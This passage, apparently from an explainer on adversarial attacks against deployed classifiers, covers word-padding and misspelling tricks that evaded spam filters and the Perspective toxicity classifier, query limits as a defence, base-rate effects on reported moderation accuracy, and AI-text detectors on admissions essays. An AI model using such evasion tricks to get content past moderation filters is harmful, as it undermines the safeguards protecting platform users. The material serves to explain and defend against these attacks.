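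Most of the attackers could also see the result and try again. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed 112 words when he had to guess, and 29 when he could test them. Limiting the number of tries therefore makes many of these tricks harder, even if the classifier stays the same.

Repairs have worked best against tricks the developer already knew about. Retraining spam filters stopped spammers from evading them by adding words common in legitimate email. Perspective, a toxicity classifier, learned to catch the misspellings that had fooled it in 2017, but a year later it could be fooled by adding the word "love" to a toxic comment.

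### How often deployed systems fail

Famous failures probably make these systems seem to go wrong more often than they do, because tricks that don't work rarely make the news. The people who publish results may also have a stake in them. Graham-Cumming pointed out that two companies selling other kinds of spam filter claimed that added words defeated Bayesian filters, while a company selling a Bayesian filter claimed that they hardly ever did. He also tried a new attack of his own, which filled a filter's memory with invented words. It took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 real spam messages delivered.

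A trick can also succeed often when the overall error rate is low. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 comments contain disguised insults, and that the disguise works 80% of the time. If the moderator misclassifies 1% of the other 9,900, it makes 80 + 99 = 179 mistakes, an error rate of 1.8%. The platform can truthfully report 98.2% accuracy, even though its moderator misses most of the insults from people trying to evade it. Overall accuracy is less reassuring for a spam filter, because almost everyone who sends spam wants to get past the filter.

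Failures can also go unnoticed. Jian and colleagues started with 5,002 posts that came to light only because users had reported them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used GPTZero and Pangram on real college applications and found that they seldom flagged human writing as fully AI-written. The study could not estimate how many AI-written essays the detectors had missed, because there was no way to know which applicants had used AI.
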